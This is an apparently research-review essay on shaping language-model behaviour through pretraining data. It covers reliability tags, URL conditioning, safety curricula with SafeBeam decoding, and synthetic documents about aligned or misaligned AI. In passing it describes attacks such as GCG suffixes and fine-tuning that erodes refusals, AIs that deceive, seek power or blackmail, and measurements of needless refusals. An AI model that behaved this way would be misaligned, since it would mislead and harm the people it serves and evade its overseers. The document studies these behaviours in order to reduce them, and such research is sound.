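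The experiment used random strings as aliases for 4,000 famous people. Some training examples were definitions, which consisted of one of two tags, an alias and a name, as in "*tag* xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions about the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from the data.

In the first stage, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on definitions and questions together. For 1,000 people, the first tag marked a reliable definition, and the answers fitted the person named. For another 1,000, the second tag marked an unreliable definition, and the answers never fitted. For example, an alias might be defined as Socrates but have answers describing someone who had lived in the UK.

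The second stage used only definitions, all about new people, with 320 carrying each of these two tags. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing any tag. The model more often answered as if a definition were true when that definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage which statements to rely on in the second, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

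The paper calls the differences "small but significant", and they held over 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and also appeared in Llama 2 7B. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge thesis that includes this work, points out that the loss treats all the statements identically. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well in training, so the unreliable tag reduced how much the model used a definition without reducing how well it memorised it.

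When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new third tag than on those with the reliable tag, which complicates the idea that it learned to trust the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this result, and it didn't happen when they combined the two stages. Comparing the unreliable tag with the new one is more useful for demoting text, and definitions with the unreliable tag did worst of the three.

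The mechanism is also uncertain. The model might look up a definition's tag when it answers and ignore definitions tagged as unreliable, but a linear probe on its activations failed to recover which tag an alias had carried. An explanation based on gradients has more support. After the first stage, updates on reliably tagged definitions were more closely aligned with updates on the matching questions than updates on unreliably tagged ones were, so learning a reliably tagged definition also improved the answers.

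The effect depended on conditions that web text won't meet. It largely disappeared when the alias came after the name, and it weakened as batches grew. The researchers tested it only on toy data, and a false definition is much simpler than a habit of flattering people.

### The source address as a tag

Most web pages already come with a label, their address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and dropped it for the last 10%. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model was not trained to predict the domain name.

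A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Each result comes from a single run, although the researchers argue that the variance between runs should be low.

Replacing every domain with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the gain came from marking which documents belonged together, not from the words in the address. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that the model inferred which groups were useful and learned more from them, which would resemble implicit meta-learning on real text.

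In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a narrower benefit. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, labelling 90% of documents throughout training. Using full web addresses as labels raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but by 0.2 points without examples. They couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

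Quality labels did worse than URLs. A score for educational value lowered the average from 46.7% to 45.8% without examples and made almost no difference with them. The corpus had already been selected for high quality, so the scores may have varied too little to be informative. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that fine-grained quality scores helped but coarse ones did not. A good-or-bad tag is about as coarse as a label can be. However, these studies measured capability, and Korbak and colleagues changed behaviour with only two tags.

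Web addresses can also steer what a model writes. Gao and colleagues found that starting the prompt with en.wikipedia.org made the text less toxic, and the effect was stronger in the model trained with addresses. But an address can't distinguish a forum's explanations from its flattery, because both come from the same domain.

### When tags are wrong

A tag is only as good as the grader that assigns it. Suppose that 60% of the replies to bad business plans flatter the writer and the rest are frank. If p is the share that flatters, u is the share of flattering replies that wrongly get the good tag, and v is the share of frank replies that rightly get it, a model that matched the training data would flatter after a good tag with probability

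up / (up + v(1 − p))

The table applies this to four hypothetical graders.

| Grader | Flattering replies tagged good | Frank replies tagged good | Flattery after a good tag | Flattery after a bad tag | Flattery with no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fairly accurate | 20% | 90% | 25% | 92% | 60% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Likes flattery | 90% | 60% | 69% | 27% | 60% |

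The last grader is a realistic danger, because Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. A classifier trained on such preferences could tag flattery as good, and the finished model would then flatter more than one trained without tags.

Developers can amplify a tag's effect when the model writes. Fan and colleagues computed the model's score for each possible next token (its logit) with and without the label, then used

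plain score + γ · (labelled score − plain score)

with γ usually set to 1.5. If a whole reply were one choice between flattery and frankness, this would reduce the fairly accurate grader's 25% to about 14%. For the grader that likes flattery, it would raise 69% to about 73%, so amplification makes a bad label worse.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested wrong tags by varying how often the reliable tag marked a correct definition. At 50%, the tag carried no information and the model ignored it. The more often the tag was right, the more the model relied on it. At 95%, the model absorbed false definitions that had the reliable tag more than true ones that had the unreliable tag. An error in a source that is nearly always right may therefore do more damage when the source is labelled, and a spammer who gets text into such a source would benefit from its reputation.

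### When tags are missing

The last column of the table is 60% for every grader. Without a tag, a model that matched its training data would average over the tagged cases and flatter as often as flattery appears in the corpus. Conditional training lets developers ask for less flattery, but they have to include the tag every time because the training doesn't make the model less flattering by default.

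Capability can also suffer when a model depends on labels. Gao and colleagues trained one model with a web address on every document and tested it without any. Its average score was 50.3%, more than five points below that of ordinary training. Leaving 10% of the training text unlabelled gave an average of 56.4% when that text was spread throughout training and 56.7% when it came at the end. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) gives a possible reason. In its experiments on text from artificial grammars, training with labels made models worse at working out the hidden context from a short prompt, perhaps because the label had usually supplied it.

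Finishing training with unlabelled text fixes the capability problem but could undo the change in behaviour. If that text includes ordinary flattering replies, the model learns to flatter when there is no tag. Developers could instead remove tags only from text with a good score, so that the model associates a missing tag with good text. Finishing with such text would also demote flattery by order, by keeping it out of the final stretch. Sam and colleagues tested a related approach in 2026, a tag for harmful content alone, along with a decoding method called SafeBeam.

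Users can also supply the wrong tag. Starting the prompt with the address of 4chan's boards lowered the score of Gao and colleagues' model on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 53.6%, while a trivia site's address raised it to 60.9%. A company that runs its own model can block a special tag, but it can't easily stop people from typing a web address. Anyone who downloads an open model can deliberately use its tag for bad text.

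### After post-training

Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues turned their models into assistants and then checked whether the labels still worked. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their toxicity and personal-information models on language-understanding tasks but measured only accuracy.

Labels seem to keep working after some unlabelled training. In Gao and colleagues' main model, addresses still affected the output even though the last 16 billion training tokens contained none. The "Okay" cue in Olmo 3 also still worked after the model trained on mid-training text without the word.

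A surviving tag might still be useless in an assistant. Post-training conversations normally have no pre-training tags, so the model learns to answer users without them. Developers could put the good tag before every assistant reply in post-training and at deployment. But if the preference data rewarded giving in to users, the model would learn to do so even after the good tag. A test would need to put a tagged and an untagged base model through the same post-training, then measure flattery with and without the tag.

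### A tag for sycophancy

None of these experiments labelled sycophantic text, which would be harder to label than abuse. A classifier can usually recognise an insult from one sentence, but to tell whether "This is a brilliant plan" is sycophantic, it has to read the plan and judge it. Of the three tasks that Korbak and colleagues chose, code style is the most similar to this, because whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it.

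Reading the whole exchange requires a more capable grader, which uses more compute. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a short topic label for every document, which took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pre-training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Developers could reduce the compute needed by training a small model to imitate a large model's grades, as Peng and colleagues did.

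They could also label only the instruction data, which is the main suspected cause of Olmo 3's jump in capitulation and made up only about 6 billion tokens of its mid-training mix. But if ordinary assistant examples are enough to bring out sycophancy, as Gupta and colleagues' experiment suggests, even a perfect grader would find little in that data to label.

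## Holding back harmful text until part-way through training

Developers could also train a model on only safe text at first, then add harmful text that has been labelled or rewritten. Sam and colleagues tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. This is probably the most direct test of a safety curriculum so far, but they measured how often models complied with harmful requests, not how sycophantic they were.

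### Treating harmful text

The treated text came from *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the text, and the researchers kept the higher score. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. Graders can make mistakes, too. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers considered using as a grader, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because it treated a joke about a glowing ball in the sky sending out radiation as a danger to readers.

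The treatment depended on the score.

| Material | Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Pages scoring 0 | None | The original page |
| Pages scoring 1–3 | Contextual rewriting | The same subject, with an explanation of the harm |
| Pages scoring 4 or 5 | Refusal dialogue | One person asks for something harmful and another declines |
| Refusal dialogues | Moral education | An article about why the request was wrong |
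| Unsafe passages | Tagging | The original passage with a warning token scattered through it |

In one example of rewriting, the original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a short caption and some website menus. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and how racism led to them. A model trained on the conversation still learns about lynchings, but from text that condemns them. The published excerpt leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can lose facts.

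The refusal dialogues explain why a request is harmful and sometimes suggest an alternative. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations, such as student and teacher, to make the dialogues more diverse.

The tag is a special token that the software inserts at random positions in harmful passages. The number of tags equals 5% of the passage's length in tokens, so a harmful page of 2,000 tokens would contain about 100. Safe text gets no tags, whereas conditional training gives every scored segment a good or a bad tag.

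### Choosing words with SafeBeam

Because the model learns to predict the tag, the tag's probability can serve as a warning while the model generates text. The decoding method SafeBeam uses this idea to modify beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends them one token at a time.

At each step, SafeBeam lists likely next tokens for every partial answer. It then runs the model one token further to find the probability that the tag would come next for each candidate, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. From the rest, it keeps the answers with the highest overall probability under the model.

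Suppose the text so far is "The dog next door barked all night, so I", and SafeBeam can keep only one answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned | 0.35 | 0.40 | Discarded |
| called | 0.30 | 0.02 | Kept |
| hit | 0.15 | 0.25 | Discarded |
| moved | 0.10 | 0.01 | Passes the tag check but is less likely than "called" |

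Ordinary beam search would have kept "poisoned". But SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are harmful. It also needs more computation, because the model has to process every candidate before SafeBeam can discard any.

### Results with treatment from the start

Maini and colleagues used all these treatments from the start of pre-training. They then trained the models as assistants on instruction data that included safety examples, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. This kind of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

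| Pre-training text | Attack success after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Pages scoring 0 only | 43.8% |
| Those pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tagged harmful text | 8.4% |

The last row appears to include SafeBeam as well as the tag. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than rewriting (10.2) or refusal dialogues (8.5), although Maini and colleagues write that it brought the largest gain. They added the treatments in a fixed order, so another order might have given different gains.

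The models differed much less before the maths training. Maini and colleagues describe attack success after instruction tuning as near zero for all of them, but they also write that maths training nearly quadrupled the rate for the model trained on unfiltered text, which implies about 10% beforehand. On either figure, testing the models only before the maths training would have missed most of the difference that appeared after it.

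Maini and colleagues included some tagged examples in the instruction data so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly through post-training, and the tag still worked after the maths training. When they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, attack success was about 30%. That comparison supports tagging in pre-training, but the model that saw tags only in instruction tuning had also trained on far fewer of them.

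The fine-tuning in these tests used harmless examples. Anyone who downloads an open model can also fine-tune it on harmful examples, which would be a harder test of the protection.

### Four start times

Sam and colleagues kept the treatments and varied when they began. Until then, each model trained only on safe text.

| Treated text starts after | Safe text only | Mix that includes treated text |
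|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | None | All 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | First 120 billion tokens | Last 480 billion |
| 60% | First 360 billion tokens | Last 240 billion |
| 100% (never) | All 600 billion tokens | None |

The 100% condition is therefore plain filtering. The researchers ran one version of the experiment with all the treatments and another without the tag.

The researchers tested the models after pre-training, after instruction tuning, and after one pass over GSM8K. They gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, and gave the later versions requests from four standard safety benchmarks. For ordinary decoding, they sampled each token from the model's ten most likely choices. In a separate test, they used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure".

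The table shows which start time gave the lowest attack success.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Maini and colleagues' results give an idea of the scale, because the 0% start follows their recipe and the 100% condition matches their model trained only on pages scoring 0. After maths training, attacks in their study succeeded 20.0% of the time against the model trained with treated but untagged text and 43.8% of the time against the model trained on safe text alone.

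SafeBeam generally worked best when the model had trained on tagged text from the start. Against the GCG attack, however, introducing tagged text 20% or 60% of the way through training was much safer than using it from the start or never. Sam and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The attack searched only for a suffix that would elicit the word "Sure" and didn't account for SafeBeam, so an attacker who did might get different results.

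The researchers describe the best start time inconsistently across the paper. In the abstract, they conclude that earlier is generally better. In the results, they recommend 20% or 60% for ordinary decoding, but in the conclusion they emphasise 0% or 20%. For models fine-tuned on maths, they favour about 20% in the text but 0% or 20% in the chart caption. Some of the confusion comes from the word "early", which they use in one passage for starts at both 20% and 60%. Their results are much stronger evidence for adding treated text at some point than for any particular start time.

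### Why safe text alone may not be enough

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to harmful requests. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that including some toxic text in pre-training made toxicity easier to correct later.

Sam and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this explanation, because their safe-only model was also trained without the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues. It may have done badly because it had less safety training, rather than because it had seen less harmful text. They also didn't train a model on unfiltered text for comparison. Maini and colleagues did, and neither that model nor their safe-only model was trained on the special safety data in pre-training. After maths training, the unfiltered model was 5 points safer than the safe-only one. This is better evidence for this explanation, though variation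 between training runs might account for some of the small gap.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. The paper contrasts this with the weaker results of filtering toxic or generally harmful text, and hypothesises that filtering is suited to suppressing unwanted knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words more easily than it can work out a laboratory procedure it has never seen.

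Flattery is more like the insult, because a model that had never seen a flattering reply would still know the words "brilliant" and "plan". Post-training could then teach it to call too many plans brilliant.

The safe-only text in these experiments probably contained plenty of flattery, because a forum reply praising a bad business plan would probably score 0 for harm. The refusal dialogues cover harmful requests on topics such as harassment, malware, fraud and privacy, and learning to refuse these is different from learning to disagree. A model could decline to write malware and still tell its user that the business plan is excellent. Treating sycophancy would require rewriting the flattering reply to explain what was wrong with the plan.

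### Capability and needless refusals

Maini and colleagues found little effect on capability when they applied the treatments from the start. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered text, 42.7% with safe text alone, 43.5% with rewritten pages added, and 42.9% with refusal dialogues and moral education as well. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 35.2% with unfiltered text and 33.3% with all three treatments, so the model may have learned slightly fewer facts. These figures don't show whether starting later would reduce capability more.

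Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Sam and colleagues tested for this with instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. With ordinary decoding, models that started earlier on treated text complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they did give were more helpful. For SafeBeam, the researchers also counted cases where the model produced the tag, since a developer could then stop the answer and substitute a stock refusal.

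Alpaca is a fairly easy test for needless refusals because most of its requests don't sound dangerous. Maini and colleagues used 300 harmless requests chosen to look harmful, which models are more likely to refuse. They report no apparent loss of helpfulness on that test, though in their introduction they mention modest effects from over-refusal.

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the final layer's activations to distinguish safe from unsafe text, using 500 examples of each. The probes worked best on models that had trained on treated text from the start, particularly with tags. SafeBeam depends on the model recognising harmful text, which may explain why it benefited from an early start. But with ordinary decoding, the models with the clearest separation weren't the safest, so recognising harmful text didn't reliably stop a model from producing it.

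### Start time or amount

Sam and colleagues state in their abstract that they kept the underlying data fixed and varied only the timing. But the start time also changed how much treated text each model saw. If treated text made up 20% of the mix once it entered (an invented figure), a model trained on it from the start would see 120 billion tokens of it, compared with 96 billion if it entered 20% of the way through training and 48 billion if it entered 60% of the way through. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they didn't control the amount of treated text.

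With ordinary decoding, starting at 0% supplied the most treated text but usually wasn't the safest, which rules out the simplest alternative to timing, that more treated text is always better. An intermediate amount could still be best, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. In most of the SafeBeam results, the earliest start was best, and the amount of tagged text explains that advantage as well as timing does.

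The differences between start times could also be due to chance. The charts show variation over five seeds, but according to the appendix, these are five samples of answers from the same model. For the probes, some captions refer to five training runs, while the appendix describes training the probe with five seeds on each model. The paper doesn't describe any repeated pre-training runs, so a second model trained with the same start time could differ by more than the charts suggest. SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its results have no error bars.

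Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since each model took 32 H100 GPUs between six and seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. But two more models would allow a much better test of timing. The model that started at 60% trained on 360 billion tokens of safe text and then 240 billion of the treated mix. Researchers could train another with the same 240 billion tokens at the beginning and a third with them in the middle. All three would train on the same text in the same concentration, but at different points in training.

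Maini and colleagues believe that risks absorbed early in pre-training are the hardest to remove, which they call the "Outer Onion Hypothesis". Sam and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because their models started with either safe text or treated text. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer started with untreated, harmful text from a doubtful forum and added corrective text later.

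There is some evidence that safety data added late in training can have a lasting effect. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that adding safety data during mid-training made base models safer, and that attack success stayed low after supervised fine-tuning on general data with no safety prompts. After reinforcement learning, the models with safety mid-training were still safer than those without it, and were also more useful. Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit without redoing all of pre-training, at least for harmful requests.

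## Adding text about well-behaved AI throughout or at the end

Besides refusal dialogues, which show a model how to answer harmful requests, developers can add text that simply describes AI systems behaving well, such as a news story about a program that reports a security flaw instead of hiding it. They leave the doubtful text in the corpus and hope that the new text outweighs it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested adding such text both throughout training and near the end. They measured how often models chose to deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' wishes. Their questions covered sycophancy among many other topics.

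### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The web contains a lot of text about AI going wrong, from film plots about murderous computers to technical papers on models that deceive their developers. A base model learns to continue text about any kind of character, and in a typical prompt that character is an AI assistant. If the AIs in the corpus mostly lie and seize power, then text in which the assistant does the same becomes a likely continuation. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what a model's developers or users intend.

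Descriptions of AI influence a model's behaviour less directly than flattering replies do. A flattering forum reply is an example of the behaviour, whereas a film summary describes an AI in the third person, and the model has to apply that description to its own answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had already seen a small version of this transfer when models used tagged definitions to answer questions in a different format.

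### The corpora and the questions

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training text, which included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. They trained one model on the ordinary corpus, a second on a filtered version, and two more on the ordinary corpus with about 1% synthetic text (5.5 billion tokens in all) added in both stages.

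The filter removed every document that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and every document that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a negative word such as "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pre-training text, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. They designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it also caught harmless text, such as a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking.

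To make the synthetic text, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety and write 2,671 questions. Each describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents per question in which the AI chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters and film summaries, and each explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

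Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers wrote no documents for these, so they could check whether any effect went beyond the dilemmas in the synthetic text.

### Outweighing bad text and filtering it

The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. Half of the versions reversed the order of the options.

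| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered corpus | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary corpus with misaligned documents | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary corpus with aligned documents | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered corpus with aligned documents | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Filtering out about 50 billion tokens reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 31%. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents to the unfiltered data reduced them to 9%. Filtering the data as well lowered the rate by only another 5 points on the article questions and 2 points on the textbook questions.

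Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned too little about the dilemmas. Its training data rarely or never showed an AI facing a high-stakes decision, while the aligned documents often described both the temptation and the reason for resisting it. Maini and colleagues similarly got better results from rewriting harmful pages than from removing them.

The simple counting model from the forum example can't explain all of this. If the aligned documents lowered the rate to 9% by outnumbering the examples already in the corpus, the same number of misaligned documents should have raised it to about 89%, but it rose only to 51%. Perhaps a model needs more examples to learn deceit as normal conduct because writers in the rest of the corpus condemn it so consistently, or perhaps documents about misconduct also teach a model to recognise it.

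The scores near 50% need some caution because guessing would also produce them. The ordinary model was the most biased towards a particular option position, so some of its 45% could reflect difficulty with the format instead of a misaligned tendency. But guessing can't account for the 74% rate reached when the researchers added the misaligned documents only at the end of training.

### The same comparison after post-training

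All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, following Olmo 3's recipe without its reinforcement-learning stage. The researchers tested each model both without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and with one describing it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". These are the results on the article questions.

| Pre-training text | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
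|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered corpus | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| With misaligned documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| With aligned documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

The aligned documents still made a large difference, although their advantage over the ordinary corpus shrank from 36 points to 22 without a system prompt. Filtering lost most of its benefit. On the textbook questions, also without a system prompt, the ordinary model scored 29.2% and the model trained with aligned documents scored 9.6%.

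Post-training made the aligned-document model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in Olmo 3's post-training data, which mostly teach models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests.

The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout ended up better aligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. Tice and colleagues point to Li and colleagues' work on toxic text, where early exposure made toxicity easier to correct. But the post-training here had few examples aimed at deception or power-seeking, so it's unclear what would have corrected the model. Its misaligned choices had also fallen sharply before post-training, in the first 8 billion tokens of mid-training, while the data still contained documents about misaligned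 AI at the same rate. Tice and colleagues say they have no obvious explanation.

Tests with a shorter system prompt give mixed evidence about the proposed mechanism. Telling the ordinary model only "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate of misaligned choices from 34.9% to 41.0%, as expected if its training data had taught it that AIs behave badly. The same prompt barely changed the rate for the filtered model or the model trained with aligned documents. But it lowered the rate for Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, even though they were also trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

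Olmo 3's released 7-billion-parameter model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with no system prompt. This is close to the 13.2% for the model with aligned documents, although nobody had added these documents to Olmo 3's corpus. With the longer system prompt, OLMo 2 scored 7.7%, better than the 9.3% in the table. Both models differ from Tice and colleagues' in many ways, including much longer pre-training, but their scores suggest that the documents might help less when a model has more extensive ordinary training.

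### Throughout, in mid-training, or in the last billion tokens

The researchers also made versions of their ordinary pre-trained model with synthetic documents added only in mid-training. For a third placement, they trained the mid-trained model on another billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from the mid-training mix. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions, which the post-trained models answered without a system prompt.

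| Documents | Where they appear | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
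| Misaligned | Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In base models, documents added later had more effect in both directions, even though the late versions were trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text. Testing only base models would therefore have made adding the text at the end look much better than adding it throughout.

Adding aligned documents throughout the run gave the lowest rate after post-training, but only 2 points below final insertion. With the longer system prompt, the two were nearly equal, at 9.3% and 9.4%. On the filtered corpus without a system prompt, final insertion did better, at 11.9% against 15.6%. These results don't show a dependable advantage for adding the documents throughout, and final insertion is far cheaper. Developers can apply it to an existing base model, whereas each complete training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly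 $35,000.

It is harder to tell whether the timing itself matters. The models with documents throughout saw the same synthetic text in mid-training as the mid-training-only versions, plus another 5 billion tokens of it earlier, so the comparison changes both the amount and the timing. Adding the early documents lowered the post-trained rate by 11 points with aligned documents and by 18 points with misaligned ones.

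If early documents help regardless of which action the AI takes in them, familiarity with the dilemmas may matter more than the example the AI sets. The result could also be due to chance, because each model with documents throughout came from its own pre-training run, while the late versions all started from the ordinary model's checkpoint.

The comparison between mid-training and the final billion tokens is better controlled, because both used the same 500 million synthetic tokens. The learning rate also followed the same schedule in each stage, rising to 0.000225 and then falling to zero along a cosine curve, so it averaged about half the peak. Because the documents were spread evenly through each stage, their summed learning rate was about the same in both. Text saved for the end of training usually arrives when the learning rate is lowest, but raising the rate again for the final stage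 kept that from happening to all of the last documents.

However, synthetic text made up 1% of the mid-training mix and 50% of the final one. Ordinary text also followed most of the synthetic documents in mid-training, but much less of it followed them in the final stage. The final versions also trained on a billion more tokens than the baseline, and there was no control trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. Any of these differences could explain why the base model's rate fell from 6.0% to 0.9%.

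*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained an existing Llama model on synthetic documents and raises the same uncertainty about its own results. It notes that text learned last may have a larger effect, but that mixing the documents into the whole of pre-training might work better. Placing the same block of documents at different points in training, at the same learning rate, would isolate the effect of position, both here and for Sam and colleagues' treated text.

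### Effects on capability

After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven capability benchmarks and the filtered model 0.48. The model with aligned documents throughout averaged 0.45, and both models with the documents added late averaged 0.47. Tice and colleagues call the loss minimal, but some scores fell by much more than the average. With documents throughout, accuracy on easy school science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.74. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, it fell from 0.66 to 0.55, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Adding the documents late avoided most of the loss in science but lowered the general knowledge score from 0.53 to 0.47.

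The researchers note that they shuffled the data differently for the models that saw the documents throughout training, and that they didn't have the resources to repeat runs and measure ordinary variation. Some of the drops could therefore be unrelated to the documents.

### Are the questions too close to the documents?

The aligned documents may have trained the models to pass the test, since the researchers generated thousands of documents from each article question, each arguing for the choice scored as right. The researchers respond by pointing to the textbook set, where the rate fell from 40% to 6% without any matching documents, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. But Claude wrote both sets in the same style, with the same two-option format and many of the same themes, so the textbook questions still closely resemble the training text.

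Results with documents less like the test strengthen the objection. Tice and colleagues tried adding public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. They also tried stories about a virtuous character named only by a special token. Both kinds of fiction did much worse than the documents built from dilemmas. They accept that the dilemma documents may have done better mainly because they resemble the test, but also point out that many of the tokens in novels are about plot and scenery.

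The questions also measure which answer a model selects, which can differ from what it would do. Given the longer system prompt, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time, but it chose that option 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The right answer is evidently easy to recognise, and a model can recognise it without acting on it in a long task. The researchers reply that models this small can't carry out such tasks, and that they preferred to train several small models on different corpora rather than one or two stronger ones. They also checked the test by fine-tuning models on harmful advice, and those models gave misaligned answers more often, as expected.

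A few of the labels are debatable. In one question, an AI has information that would help solve a safety problem but isn't authorised to use the channel needed to share it. The test counts using the channel as aligned and staying within the rules as misaligned.

Each combination of corpus and placement had only one training run. The error bars show variation between prompts, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ. Tice and colleagues respond that earlier work, including *PolyPythias*, found training fairly stable across random seeds. If so, variation between runs probably doesn't explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it could explain a 2-point gap between placements.

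### A test on a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and questions, with no safety training.

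The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, with smaller gaps than in the original study. The order mostly disappeared in other tests. OpenAI used seven sets of chat tests, including one for deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic and one that tempts the model to blackmail someone. Compared with the model trained on misaligned documents, the model trained on aligned documents scored about the same on five sets, better on blackmail, and worse on concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

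On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of document. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent subject, regardless of how the AI in the story behaved. This fits the puzzling result in the smaller models, where early documents of both kinds reduced misaligned choices after post-training.

In agentic tests, where the model takes a series of actions, such as writing code that has to pass impossible checks, the three models' average scores weren't significantly different. OpenAI ran each condition once, used no ordinary text alongside the documents, and says 340 million tokens may have been too few. It also added the documents only after pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding them throughout would have had more effect on the agentic tests.

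### How little later training can override the documents

Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one motive. An assistant that praises a good plan may be honest or may be trying to please. Documents from earlier in training could affect which motive the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found such an effect using documents about the rules a model should follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values after earlier training on documents about different rules.

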